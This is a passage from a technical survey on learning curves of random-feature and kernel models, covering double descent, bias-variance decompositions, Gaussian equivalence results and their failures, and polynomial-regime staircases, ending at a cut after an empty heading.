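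The formulas also give the learning curve of a network of fixed width. With N = 600, d = 100 and τ² = 0.5 again, the error falls to 0.64 at about 170 samples, then climbs to 0.83 at 300 and diverges at 600. It returns to 0.64 only at nearly 1,200 samples. With unlimited data it levels off at m = 0.067, because 600 noisy measurements cannot determine β·x exactly. More data therefore hurts this student over a wide range, as it did the linear one, but the error peaks at n = N instead of n = d.

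The position of the peak depends on the number of features, which can differ from the number of random weight vectors. *A random matrix analysis of random Fourier features*, by Liao, Couillet and Mahoney, studies students that take both the cosine and the sine of each wᵢ·x, so every weight vector yields two features and the peak comes at N = n/2. Their formula uses the similarities between the actual training inputs and needs very few assumptions about the distribution of the data. It corrects the infinite-width kernel by two numbers, one for the cosines and one for the sines, and both corrections vanish when N is far larger than n.

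### The nonlinear part of the teacher

The variance F*² of the part that the student cannot learn appears twice in the theorem, once added to the label noise and once as error that the student cannot reduce. At N = 600 and n = 300, for example, replacing label noise of variance 0.5 with a nonlinear part of variance 0.5 raises the error from 0.83 to 1.33. A constant prediction would have an error of 1.5. More data alone would not help. Behrooz Ghorbani and co-workers had already shown that random features can fit only the linear part unless N grows about as fast as d².

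Mei and Montanari tested this with d = 100, n = 300 and three teachers whose linear part is the first input coordinate x₁:

- x₁ with label noise of variance 0.5
- x₁ + (x₁² − 1)/2 without noise
- x₁ + x₁x₂/√2 without noise

The noise and the nonlinear part together have variance 0.5 in each case, and both count toward the error against noisy labels, so the formula predicts the same error for all three teachers. Mei and Montanari trained ReLU networks of many widths, averaging over 20 runs, with penalties of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻³. The three sets of errors lay very close together and followed the predicted curve. This supports the formula beyond the cases the theorem covers, because the theorem assumes a random function with no preferred direction, while the two nonlinear teachers are fixed functions of one or two coordinates. They suspect that the formula holds for any fixed nonlinear function, but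 have not proved it.

### Very wide networks have a built-in ridge

When N is much larger than d, the learning curve follows from that of the linear student in the previous section. As with the noisy mixtures there, noise in the features acts like a ridge penalty. Under the activation split, the product of two samples' features, averaged over hidden units, is μ0² + μ1²(x·x′)/d for different samples x and x′. A sample's product with itself has an additional term μ*², and the explicit penalty adds αλ to this same term, where α = n/d. The constant μ0² only changes the intercept and does not affect the limiting error.

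A very wide network is therefore equivalent to a linear student trained with the ridge penalty

(μ*² + αλ)/(αμ1²).

This is positive even when λ is zero, so it is another case of self-induced regularisation. Mei and Montanari warn that at moderate widths the inner products between different samples fluctuate too much for this simple description to be accurate.

For ReLU with α = 3 and λ = 0, the built-in penalty is 0.121. The equation for the effective ridge gives κ = 0.169, so the student shrinks each coefficient by 14.5%. In the notation used for the linear student, B is 0.021 and D/n is 0.244. Dividing both by 1 − 0.244 gives a bias factor of 0.028 and a variance factor of 0.32, as in the last row of the table. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 2, the test error is 0.028 + 0.5 × 0.32, or 0.189 using unrounded factors. The linear student's error is 0.186 at its best penalty, τ²/α = 0.167, so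 tuning the penalty of a very wide ReLU network would barely reduce the error here.

The same comparison shows when no explicit penalty is needed. The best total penalty is 1/(α × SNR), and the built-in penalty is 1/(αr). If the signal-to-noise ratio is at least r, the built-in penalty is already as large as the best one or larger. The error first falls and then rises as the total penalty grows, so any explicit penalty would only make it worse. If the ratio is below r, the best explicit penalty makes up the difference and equals (μ1²/SNR − μ*²)/α. Zero explicit ridge is therefore optimal exactly when

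SNR ≥ μ1²/μ*².

The sample size cancels out of this condition. For ReLU the critical ratio is 2.75 whether there are 3 samples per input or 30. (The December 2020 version of the paper prints the two inequalities of this result the wrong way round, and defines one symbol both as μ1/μ* and as its square. Its abstract and plots agree with the condition given here.)

Above the critical ratio, the best very wide network fits its training labels almost perfectly, including the noise, but other students can do better. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 and α = 3, the network's built-in ridge penalty is 0.121, nearly twice the best value of 0.067. Its error is 0.092, compared with 0.087 for a linear student with the best penalty. An activation function closer to linear would have a smaller built-in penalty and do better on this task, because only the linear part of the teacher is learnable.

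### Which randomness causes the peak

Mei and Montanari's bias diverges because they average only over the label noise, so it still contains the randomness of the first layer and of the training inputs. Bias usually means the error left after averaging over everything random, which should shrink as the network gets wider.

d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, separated these contributions with the replica method. They average the student's prediction over the label noise, then over the first-layer weights, then over the training inputs, and record how much variance disappears at each step. The noise and initialisation variances diverge at N = n. The sampling variance and the remaining bias do not. Without a penalty, both have a kink at the threshold and stay constant beyond it.

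For the running example, with N = 600, n = 300 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 2, the error of 0.834 splits into 0.661 from label noise, 0.145 from initialisation, 0.007 from the sampling of inputs and 0.021 from the true bias. The true bias is m², and m stops changing once N exceeds n, so all of the improvement from extra width beyond that point comes from lower variance. According to d'Ascoli and colleagues, the student at the threshold overfits both the random noise in the labels and the deterministic noise from the nonlinear remainders, and additional features average both out.

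Averaging several networks should have a similar effect. Suppose we train K networks with independent first layers on the same data and average their outputs. Beyond the threshold and without a penalty, the gap between the test error and E∞ shrinks by a factor of K. In the running example, averaging two networks of 600 units gives an error of 0.51, and averaging ten gives 0.25. d'Ascoli and colleagues checked their formula at d = 200 with K equal to 1, 2 and 10, and the simulated peaks shrank as predicted.

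When N is already above n, using K times as many units in a single network reduces the error more than averaging K networks. With 1,200 units the error is 0.40, compared with 0.51 for the average of two networks of 600. But widening a network can also move it onto the peak. When n = 300, doubling the width from 150 to 300 units makes the error infinite, whereas averaging two networks of 150 units cannot raise the expected error above the 1.12 of one. Averaging also takes less computation. Solving the ridge equations directly takes time proportional to N³, so doubling the width multiplies the time by eight, while fitting a second network only doubles it.

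d'Ascoli and colleagues also report that infinitely many networks with almost no penalty beat one network with the best penalty. That comparison used n = d and a signal with 100 times the variance of the noise. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 2 and n/d = 3, the infinite average reaches 0.189 beyond the threshold, and a single very wide network with the best penalty reaches 0.186, so the advantage is not general.

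Whether the peak is attributed to initialisation depends on the order of the averages. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, point out that averaging over the data first would attribute the divergence to sampling instead. They split the variance independently of the order. Each source gets the variance it explains alone, and each combination of sources gets the additional variance they explain jointly. The single-source terms all stay finite at N = n. Two terms diverge: the joint effect of first layer and inputs, and the joint effect of first layer, inputs and label noise. The peak therefore requires the combined effect of the first layer and the sample. Label noise makes it higher but is not required.

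This implies that averaging over either first layers or training sets should remove the peak. Adlam and Pennington confirmed both in simulations with about 8,000 inputs and 16,000 samples. They calculate that averaging over first layers is usually more efficient for narrow networks, and averaging over training sets for wide ones. The comparison somewhat favors averaging over training sets, since each set is a fresh, independent sample. Someone with ten such sets could instead train one network on all of them. In practice, bagging resamples a single data set, which their formula does not describe.

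The two analyses give the same numbers and differ only in how they attribute the peak to its causes. The symmetric split is the better guide to removing the peak because it shows both remedies, while the ordered split shows only one.

### Classification with logistic and square loss

The results so far are for squared error, but classifiers more often use logistic or hinge loss. *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model* (Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues, 2020) uses the replica method to derive a formula for any convex loss, including these two, and a broad class of first-layer matrices. The formula has not been proved in that generality, but it reproduces Mei and Montanari's theorem in the case they solved and matches simulations at d = 200.

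As in the perceptron example, a few order parameters determine the error: the squared length of the fitted output weights, the squared length of the linear function of x that these weights produce, and the overlap of that function with the teacher. The student's and teacher's outputs are jointly Gaussian in the limit, so the fraction of misclassified inputs is again an angle divided by 180 degrees.

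Gerace and colleagues plot this share against N/n for a teacher that outputs the sign of β·x, with sign activations and n/d = 3. With the square loss, the peak is at N = n, where the network can first match every label exactly. With the logistic loss, the network only needs to get each sign right, and the loss can approach zero as soon as a hyperplane in feature space separates the two classes. The peak therefore comes at N < n. When n is much smaller than d, the features are close to unrelated random numbers, and this peak is at N = n/2, in line with a classical result by Thomas Cover. As n/d grows, correlations between features and labels make the classes easier to separate, and the peak moves to smaller N.

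The logistic loss gives a lower error than the square loss except in a small region around where its own error peaks. For very wide networks with the best penalty, Gerace and colleagues put the error at about 0.16 for the logistic loss and 0.17 for the square loss, so the choice of loss matters little there.

We can check the second number using the built-in ridge. The linear part of the label has variance 2/π, and the rest, with variance 1 − 2/π, acts as noise. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore 1.75, which equals r for the sign activation, so no explicit penalty is needed. The linear formula then gives an angle of 27 degrees, or an error of 0.150. The published 0.17 may describe the widest networks in the plot, since the same theory still gives about 0.18 at N = 10n without a penalty.

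The agreement is closer for a learning curve in the same paper. With a smoother, S-shaped activation, ten features per input dimension and the square loss, the error at the best ridge penalty levels off at 0.0325 as the sample grows. For this activation r is about 10.6, and the equation for m gives a missed share of 0.0104, which corresponds to an angle of 5.85 degrees and an error of 0.0325.

The formula of Gerace and colleagues also covers first layers whose weight vectors are not independent. In all their comparisons, with and without a tuned penalty, orthogonal weight vectors give lower error than independent Gaussian ones and approach the infinite-width error with fewer features. Simulations at d = 256 with two standard orthogonal matrices, Hadamard and discrete cosine, agree with the prediction.

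If each feature is treated as a noisy measurement of the input, orthogonal vectors have an advantage because they cover all directions of the input space equally, whereas independent random vectors cover some more densely than others. With N = 3d sign features and unlimited data, the student fails to capture 21% of a linear teacher's variance when the vectors are independent and 16% when they are evenly spread. A structured first layer therefore improves the student without any training, provided that its nonlinear remainders still behave like independent noise. Gerace and colleagues assume this through a condition on the weights, which they support with simulations but do not prove.

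## Proofs that features behave like Gaussian variables, and where they fail

Mei and Montanari obtained the right test error after replacing the nonlinear remainder of each hidden unit with independent Gaussian noise. Theorists have tried the same idea on many other features, including those of kernels and trained networks. They replace the features with Gaussian variables that have the same means and covariances, then solve the resulting problem exactly, which is possible for nearly any convex loss. There are proofs that the replacement leaves the errors unchanged for random features in the proportional regime when the inputs have no preferred direction, but the replacement gives wrong answers in several other simple cases.

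### The Gaussian problem and its solution

*Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues, 2021) solves the problem for a teacher and a student that receive different features. Each sample consists of two zero-mean Gaussian vectors, u for the teacher and v for the student, with given covariances within and between them. The teacher produces the label y = f₀(w*·u), where w* is a vector of weights and f₀ can be the sign function and can add noise. The student receives only v and y, and its weights a minimise the sum of a convex loss g(a·v, y) over the samples, plus a ridge penalty. For the random-feature student, u is the input x and v is the Gaussian stand-in for the hidden layer's outputs.

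On a new sample, the test error depends only on the teacher's sum w*·u and the student's output a·v. Both are Gaussian, so three numbers describe them completely:

- ρ, the variance of w*·u
- q, the variance of a·v, which measures the student's size
- m, the covariance of the two, or overlap (unrelated to the missed share m of the previous section)

With a linear teacher, the average of (a·v − w*·u)² is ρ + q − 2m. With sign labels, the student is wrong with probability arccos(m/√(ρq))/π, by the same angle formula as for the perceptron.

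For example, the least-squares student with two samples per input and noise variance 0.25 is right on average, so m = ρ = 1, but the noise makes it slightly too large, with q = 1.25. The squared error is 1 + 1.25 − 2 = 0.25, as before. The sign of the student's output differs from the sign of the teacher's 14.8% of the time.

The variance ρ is known in advance, but q and m depend on training. To find them, Loureiro and colleagues need one more number, V, which measures how far a single sample can pull its own prediction. Suppose the student has trained on all samples except one and predicts z₀ for the missing one. If it retrains with that sample included, its prediction moves to the z that minimises

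g(z, y) + (z − z₀)²/(2V).

The first term pulls the prediction z toward the label y and the second toward the old prediction. For the squared loss (z − y)²/2, this divides the gap between prediction and label by 1 + V, so the training error is the test error divided by (1 + V)², with both measured against noisy labels. For least squares with three samples per input dimension, V is 0.5, the training error is 0.67 times the noise variance, and the test error is 1.5 times the noise variance.

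The numbers V, q and m, together with three auxiliary ones, solve six coupled equations. Three contain the loss, and the other three contain the ridge penalty, the eigenvalues of the student's covariance and the teacher's coefficient along each eigenvector. So eigenvalue decay and alignment determine the learning curve for other convex losses, as they did for the linear student. Loureiro and colleagues proved the result with Gaussian comparison inequalities and also derived it with the replica method. The theorem confirms earlier replica formulas for kernel regression and support vector machines, and it includes the formula of Gerace and colleagues when the features are Gaussian.

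### Why many features add up to a Gaussian output

The same paper conjectures that real features can take the place of v "for a wide class" of data and features. The central limit theorem is the reason to expect this. The student's output is a sum of N terms, one per feature. If the features are only weakly dependent and no term dominates, the sum is close to Gaussian even when each feature is far from Gaussian.

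In *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, Goldt and Loureiro (2020) established rigorous conditions under which features behave like Gaussian variables. Their inputs come from a generative network that turns Gaussian noise into artificial data such as images. They prove how fast the relevant distributions approach Gaussian ones for single-layer generators, but have only experiments for deep, pre-trained generators. They use the result to predict the error of two-layer networks trained by one-pass stochastic gradient descent, which uses each sample once. The central limit theorem suits this kind of training because the weights at each step don't depend on the next sample.

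A student that minimises its loss on a fixed data set has weights that depend on every sample, and its outputs on those samples are usually not Gaussian. For example, a student that fits labels of +1 and −1 exactly outputs only those two values on its training data, even if the features are Gaussian. Saeed and Montanari (2022), in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, warn that this rules out the obvious proof that real and Gaussian features give the same training error, which would argue that the outputs are Gaussian in both cases.

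### Swapping one sample at a time

Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, solved this difficulty with a method that Lindeberg had used for the central limit theorem a century earlier. They start with n samples of real random features, replace the first sample's features with their Gaussian counterpart while keeping its label, and find the new minimum of the training loss. They repeat this for each remaining sample until all n are Gaussian. The total loss is a sum over n samples, so if the average change in its minimum per swap goes to zero, the loss per sample has the same limit for real and Gaussian features.

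To bound the effect of swapping sample k, Hu and Lu first leave it out. The weights fitted to the other n − 1 samples give some prediction z₀ for sample k. Putting the sample back raises the minimum loss by almost exactly

min over z of [g(z, y) + (z − z₀)²/(2γ)],

where γ plays the role of V. Two facts make this increase nearly the same, on average, for real and Gaussian features. The number γ is an average over many features and comes out almost equal in both cases, because the covariances match. And the leave-one-out weights do not depend on sample k, so the central limit theorem applies to z₀. The remaining difference per swap is of order 1/√N, up to powers of log N, and so is the difference in training error after all n swaps.

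The argument requires that adding one sample change the weights only slightly. Hu and Lu guarantee this with a strongly convex penalty such as the ridge. They also show that no single weight becomes much larger than the rest.

The test error needs another step, because the swapping argument covers only the minimum of the loss. Hu and Lu add small multiples of q and m to the loss before minimising. The derivative of the minimum with respect to each multiplier, taken at zero, is the fitted student's q or m. Real and Gaussian features have the same limiting minimum for all small multipliers, so if that minimum is differentiable, they also have the same q and m, and hence the same test error.

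The theorem covers Gaussian inputs, independent Gaussian first-layer weights, a teacher that depends on one direction of the input, and smooth convex losses such as the logistic loss. The activation function must be odd, like tanh, which excludes ReLU. Hu and Lu regard this as a limitation of the proof. Their simulations with ReLU features support this view, since the errors of the real and Gaussian models are already very close at d = 200 and n = 600.

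### Students that find a non-Gaussian direction

Saeed and Montanari extended the result to non-convex losses. Without convexity, changing one sample can make the best weights jump, so instead of following the weights through the swaps, they follow the minimum loss as all the features change gradually from Gaussian to real. They prove that the minimum loss has the same limit for Gaussian and real features, provided that the student and the teacher use only weight vectors from a "domain of Gaussianity". For any vector in this set, the weighted sum of a fresh sample's features is close to Gaussian. If the features are independent, the set contains the vectors in which every weight is small.

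They identify such a set for random features and for the tangent features of a lazy two-layer network. They also run a simulation with 200 samples and a tanh on the student's output, which makes the squared loss non-convex. The errors of the real and Gaussian models agree closely for both kinds of features.

The theorem needs further conditions to cover test error. When the student has enough parameters to fit its data exactly, the theorem covers the best and worst test error among all students that nearly do so. It doesn't determine the test error of the student that gradient descent finds.

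Two of their examples show what goes wrong outside the domain. In one, the inputs are independent values of +1 and −1, and the loss is zero when the student's output is +1 or −1. A student that puts all its weight on a single input has zero loss on any data set. With Gaussian inputs and enough samples per input, no weight vector of length 1 brings the loss close to zero. In the other example, each input vector has a single nonzero entry, √d or −√d, at a random position. All the student's weights are 1/√d or −1/√d, so the absolute value of its output is always 1. With Gaussian inputs, the average absolute output is about 0.80 for any fixed choice of signs, and minimising over the signs can only lower it.

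Saeed and Montanari conclude that a non-Gaussian output at the minimum is essentially the only way for the replacement to fail. Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, object that requiring a Gaussian output looks mild but amounts to assuming a central limit theorem for the fitted student. This is a fair criticism of how people use the theorem, because training selects directions that predict the label, and the data may be non-Gaussian in exactly those directions.

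### Why ridge regression is the safest case

With squared loss, the output does not have to be Gaussian. Putting sample k back raises the loss by (y − z₀)²/(2(1 + γ)), and the average of this square depends only on the means, variances and covariance of y and z₀. Two distributions that agree on these produce the same fit. The explicit solution also shows this. The ridge weights depend on the features through sample covariances, and the squared test error depends on the true covariances. Random matrix theory shows that the relevant properties of sample covariances are the same for a broad class of distributions.

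Yaakoubi and colleagues demonstrate this with 50 samples, each with 30 independent inputs drawn from a distribution with two peaks. The teacher is linear with noise, and the loss is (1 − η)(z − y)² + η|z − y|. The Gaussian model predicts the test error correctly at η = 0, even though a histogram of the student's outputs is clearly not Gaussian, but its prediction is wrong for any η above zero.

Loureiro and colleagues show that, under squared loss, all linear teachers that reproduce the labels lead to the same prediction, because the equations depend on the labels only through their variance and their covariances with the student's features. One can measure these on a real data set without knowing how its labels were generated.

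The Gaussian formula can fail even for ridge regression. The inputs with a single nonzero entry described above are a counterexample when the teacher is linear with variance 1, the labels are noiseless and the penalty is vanishing. The student learns a coefficient exactly if the corresponding entry is nonzero in at least one training input, and learns nothing about it otherwise. A given entry is zero in every training input with probability about e^(−α), where α = n/d, so this is also the average test error. The Gaussian formula gives 1 − α, which is 0 at α = 1, where the true error is 0.37. The entries of these inputs depend on each other so strongly that the sample covariances do not follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. Yaakoubi and colleagues exclude such inputs by assuming that smooth functions of a sample never fluctuate too much.

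### A chi-squared component in the quadratic regime

Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, found that Gaussian equivalence can fail even when the inputs are independent standard Gaussian variables. In their setting, the numbers of samples and features grow like d² instead of d, so the student can learn quadratic functions of the input.

Their simplest example is a linear student whose features are all the products xᵢxⱼ and all the squares, centred and scaled to variance 1. With d = 50 there are 1,275 features. Any such student has the form

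f(x) = (xᵀBx − trace B)/√2,

where B is a symmetric matrix that holds the weights. In the coordinates of B's eigenvectors, this is a sum of d independent terms bⱼ(zⱼ² − 1)/√2, where the bⱼ are the eigenvalues and the zⱼ are standard Gaussian. If all the eigenvalues are small, many terms contribute and the sum is nearly Gaussian. If B has a single nonzero eigenvalue, the sum is a single squared Gaussian, shifted and rescaled. This is a chi-squared variable, and adding dimensions never makes it Gaussian. The fourth moment tells the two cases apart. For functions of this purely quadratic form, scaled to variance 1, the distribution approaches a Gaussian exactly when the fourth moment approaches 3.

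Now let the teacher be a function of this form too, with variance 1 and noiseless labels. Wen and colleagues show that the ridge student's output is approximately

c × (teacher's output) + s × (independent Gaussian noise).

The noise is Gaussian because the student's errors are spread over many directions. Neither c nor s depends on the shape of the teacher's distribution. With half as many samples as features and a vanishing penalty, the formulas for the linear student give c = s = 0.5. The table uses the limiting values of the two errors to compare two teachers with the Gaussian model.

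| Teacher | Fourth moment at d = 50 | Squared test error | Wrong signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all directions | 3.24 | 0.50 | 25% |
| One direction only | 15 | 0.50 | 29% |
| Gaussian model | 3 | 0.50 | 25% |

The Gaussian model makes the same predictions for both teachers because it uses only means and covariances. This doesn't make the predictions less accurate when training and testing both use squared error. But the fraction of outputs with the wrong sign depends on the whole distribution, so it differs for the single-index teacher. With a non-quadratic training loss, the problem already arises during training, because the increase in loss from adding a sample depends on the whole distribution of z₀ and y, so the student learns different weights.

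The same thing happens with random features. In the teacher's direction u, the quadratic part of hidden unit j is proportional to (wⱼ·u)², which is about 1/d. The sum of (wⱼ·u)⁴ over all N units is about 3N/d², which vanishes in the limit when N grows like d but stays fixed when N grows like d². This is why Hu and Lu could prove that Gaussian variables can replace the features for single-index teachers in the proportional regime.

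Wen and colleagues tested the prediction with ReLU features, d = 50 and 1,250 samples. One teacher was a single-index model, a cubic polynomial of a single direction. The other was a cubic polynomial with random coefficients and the same variance in each degree, so the Gaussian model predicts the same errors for both. They trained with squared or hinge loss and measured squared error or the share of misclassified inputs. The Gaussian model was right in all four combinations for the random polynomial, but only when both training and testing used squared error for the single-index teacher.

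### Keeping the teacher's direction as it is

Wen and colleagues repair the model by replacing only the part of the features that does not depend on the important direction, u, with Gaussian variables. In their conditional Gaussian model of a single-index problem, each feature is the sum of a multiple of u·x, a multiple of (u·x)² − 1, and a Gaussian variable independent of u·x. The quadratic term is the one non-Gaussian feature that the ordinary model lacks. If the teacher depends on s directions, there are s(s + 1)/2 such features, or six for three directions. Their number does not grow with d, so Gaussian comparison inequalities still apply to everything else and lead to explicit formulas.

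The conditional model matched the simulations for both teachers and all four combinations of losses. It also predicted when the student can classify its training data perfectly. Wen and colleagues varied the number of features and the label noise at d = 50 and n = 0.45d², with 60 trials per setting. The transition to perfect classification followed the conditional model's curve and clearly departed from the Gaussian model's.

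They prove that the two models have the same limiting errors as the real features when the labels depend only on polynomials whose coefficients are spread over many directions. If the labels also depend on particular directions, only the conditional model is correct in general. The proof requires a polynomial activation function whose linear coefficient shrinks as d grows, and a ridge penalty that shrinks no faster than a power of 1/log d. The result for test error also requires a loss with enough curvature. The ReLU simulations, which use a penalty of 0.001, fall outside these assumptions.

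### A strong input direction that predicts the label

Demir and Doğan (2024), in *Input-Label Correlation Governs a Linear-to-Nonlinear Transition...*, found a setting in which random features can learn nonlinear functions within the proportional regime. Their inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction except one, where the variance is 1 + θ. The labels are a nonlinear function of a single direction. When θ = 0, the student can again learn only the linear part of its teacher and does no better than a well-tuned linear student. When θ is large and the direction that determines the label is close to the high-variance direction, the student can also learn nonlinear parts of the teacher and outperform the linear student.

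A strong, aligned direction has a similar effect to extra features in the quadratic regime. A hidden unit can pick up the quadratic part of the teacher only to the extent that its weighted sum correlates with the teacher's. With d = N = 400, this correlation is typically 0.05 at θ = 0 and about 0.22 at θ = 20 with perfect alignment. The sum of its fourth powers over all units, which was 3N/d² above, rises from 0.0075 to 3.

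In simulations with d = 400, n = 500, θ = 20 and the label's direction perfectly aligned with the strong one, the noisy linear model no longer predicts the error, and random features clearly outperform linear prediction. A model that replaces each feature with a polynomial of its weighted sum plus noise predicts the error accurately. When the two directions are almost at right angles, the noisy linear model is correct again, even at θ = 20, so strong variation in the inputs helps random features only if it also predicts the label.

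The activation split fails here, but the broader principle for ridge regression still holds. Demir and Doğan prove that two activation functions give the same errors in this setting if they produce the same covariances among features and between features and labels. Their proof assumes an odd activation function and a θ that grows more slowly than √d. The simulations with θ = √d = 20 are just beyond that range, though Demir and Doğan expect the transition to persist there.

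### Clustered data and a general criterion

Clustered inputs cause a more familiar failure. Suppose the inputs form two equally common clusters, centred at c and −c, with Gaussian noise of variance 1 around each centre. A student whose weight vector a has length 1 and satisfies a·c = 2 has outputs with two peaks, at 2 and −2. The matching Gaussian has a single peak at zero and variance 5. It puts 18% of the outputs within 0.5 of zero, whereas the true share is 6%. Outputs near zero are the hard cases for a classifier, so minimizing the logistic loss would give different weights for the clustered data and the matching Gaussian data.

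Pesce and co-workers studied such mixtures in *Are Gaussian data all you need?* (2023). According to Wen and colleagues' summary, replacing the mixture with a single Gaussian gives the wrong error if the teacher's weights correlate with the data's structure or if the clusters have different covariances. The replacement leaves the training error unchanged for squared loss with a vanishing penalty and more samples than parameters.

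One improvement is to give each cluster its own Gaussian. Dandi and co-workers argued in 2023 that the mean and covariance of each cluster are enough for general mixtures. Mai and Liao (2025) found limits to this for linear factor mixtures, in which the data within each class are sums of hidden factors that need not be Gaussian. With squared loss, the fit depends only on means and covariances, so training on the original data or on the matching Gaussian mixture gives statistically indistinguishable classifiers. But their error rate differs between the two kinds of data, because it depends on the shape of the output's distribution within each class.

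Yaakoubi and colleagues give a criterion that fits all these cases. They split the fitted weights into their average over training sets, ā, and a random deviation from it. The deviation is spread over so many directions that it only adds independent Gaussian noise to the output on a new sample. The output is therefore Gaussian if and only if ā·v is. In the quadratic example, ā is a multiple of the teacher's weights, so ā·v is chi-squared for a single-index teacher. With two clusters, ā·v has two peaks.

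The direction of ā can also be calculated when the data consist of a structured part, confined to a few directions, and independent Gaussian noise. For two clusters and a ridge penalty, ā is proportional to (λI + νC)⁻¹c, where C is the covariance of the noise and ν is a number given by the theory. If the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, the average weights therefore need not point from one cluster to the other. Any non-Gaussian part of the output comes from the structured part of the data.

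The criterion is still unproven because it relies on an extension of the Gaussian comparison inequality to non-Gaussian data, which Yaakoubi and colleagues state as a conjecture. They also assume that the fitted weights are approximately Gaussian, and say they know of no counterexample in the proportional regime.

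## Theory when samples outgrow the dimension

With a few samples per input dimension, a frozen network can learn only the linear part of its teacher. Many real data sets have far more samples per dimension. *Precise Learning Curves and Higher-Order Scaling Limits for Dot Product Kernel Regression* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of text corpora with trillions of tokens, compared with an effective input dimension of at most millions for language models. When n grows like a power of d and the inputs have no preferred direction, the learning curve descends in steps, and at each step the student can learn one more polynomial degree.

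### One polynomial degree at a time

*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) proves a result for inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere. When the number of samples n lies between d^k and d^(k+1), where d is the input dimension, and is not too close to either, kernel ridge regression learns only the best degree-k polynomial approximation to the teacher. Its test error is therefore the variance of the teacher's higher-degree part. No other method using a kernel that depends only on the inner product of two inputs does better. The result holds for any fixed teacher.

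The number of coefficients to estimate largely explains what a network can learn from a given number of samples. With d = 100 inputs, a thousand samples are plenty for the 100 linear coefficients but far too few for the d(d + 1)/2 = 5,050 quadratic ones or the 171,700 cubic ones.

The effective ridge κ from the linear student explains why the student learns the low degrees first. An infinitely wide network is a linear student whose inputs are all the polynomial terms of x. For isotropic data, all terms of the same degree have the same eigenvalue, which is the activation function's variance at that degree divided by the number of terms. For ReLU, the variance is 0.25 at degree one, 0.080 at degree two and 0.011 at all higher degrees together. With d = 100, a linear term has an eigenvalue about 160 times that of a quadratic term. With n = 1,000 and no ridge penalty, κ lies between the two eigenvalues,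 and the student learns 97% of each linear coefficient and 15% of each quadratic one. These shares approach 100% and 0% as d grows with n = d^1.5, so the flat part of the staircase is only roughly flat at d = 100.

Depth does not help in this setting, because an infinitely wide, fully connected network with lazy training has the same type of kernel at any depth. It needs nearly d³ samples to beat a constant prediction on the teacher x₁³ − 3x₁, even though this teacher depends on only one input coordinate.

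The same staircase appears when n is unlimited and N grows. A frozen network outputs a weighted sum of N functions σ(wᵢ·x), and a kernel method outputs a weighted sum of n functions of x·xₖ, one per training input, so the training inputs take the place of the random weight vectors. Ghorbani and colleagues use this substitution to derive their lower bound for kernels from the one for random features. Tangent features also follow the staircase, with the number of parameters Nd in place of N. This supports the expectation that frozen and lazy networks with the same number of parameters behave alike.

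In simulations, Ghorbani and colleagues trained random-feature students on a purely quadratic teacher with d between 20 and 100, and the students predicted no better than a constant. They used a shifted ReLU, max(0, z − 0.5), because the ordinary ReLU is a linear function plus an even function, so a network of ordinary ReLU units without biases cannot represent a cubic term at any width.

### What happens on a step

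The 2019 theorem leaves out sample sizes close to a power of d, where the student has learned part of the next degree. Misiakiewicz (2022), in *Spectrum of inner-product kernel matrices in the polynomial regime*, and Xiao and colleagues solved this case. Let M be the number of terms of degree k, and let n/M stay fixed as both grow. The test error approaches

E = F_k² × (bias factor) + (τ² + F_{>k}²) × (variance factor) + F_{>k}²,

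where F_k² is the variance of the teacher's degree-k part and F_{>k}² that of everything above it. The student has already learned the lower degrees. Mei and Montanari's theorem has the same form, with k = 1.

The two factors are the same as for an ordinary linear student with M inputs, n samples and a built-in ridge penalty. The penalty comes from the kernel's higher-degree terms, just as the very wide network's built-in ridge came from the nonlinear remainders in the proportional regime. For ReLU, the penalty is 0.36d/n on the linear step and 0.14M/n on the quadratic step.

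The teacher's higher-degree parts act as noise, so each step can have its own peak even when the labels are noiseless. Here is the formula for ReLU on the quadratic step for two teachers, with no explicit penalty or label noise. Each teacher has variance 1, not counting its linear part. One has 80% of this variance in its quadratic part and 20% in higher degrees, and the other has the reverse.

| n/M | Error, mostly quadratic teacher | Error, mostly higher-degree teacher |
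|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| very large | 0.20 | 0.80 |

For the first teacher, the error steps down without rising first. For the second, the error rises by more than half before it falls, and the student needs over four times as many samples as there are quadratic terms to bring it back to its starting value. A well-chosen explicit penalty would remove this peak, as it does for the linear student.

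A curve with several such peaks shows multiple descent. Xiao and colleagues place the peaks near n = d^k/k!, which is roughly the number of degree-k terms. At moderate d they get a better fit by counting all terms up to degree k, which gives 5,150 instead of 5,050 in the example. The peaks are high only if the built-in ridge is small. Xiao and colleagues tested this with kernels of one-layer convolutional networks, on inputs made of six patches with 14 numbers each. The error decreased smoothly when the kernel's eigenvalues fell by a factor of 2 from one level to the next, but it had several peaks when the factor was large (up to 128). Averages over 50 simulated runs followed the formula across several orders of magnitude in n.

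These results are weaker than the 2019 theorem in that both proofs assume the teacher's coefficients at degree k and above are random with no preferred direction. Misiakiewicz extended the result to a fixed teacher only by assuming a property of the kernel matrix that is unproven for k ≥ 2. Under the randomness assumption, Misiakiewicz also proved that replacing the polynomial terms with independent Gaussian variables doesn't change the limiting error. This doesn't conflict with the failures of Gaussian replacement at n of order d², because training and testing both use squared error here.

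### Which of N and n is the bottleneck

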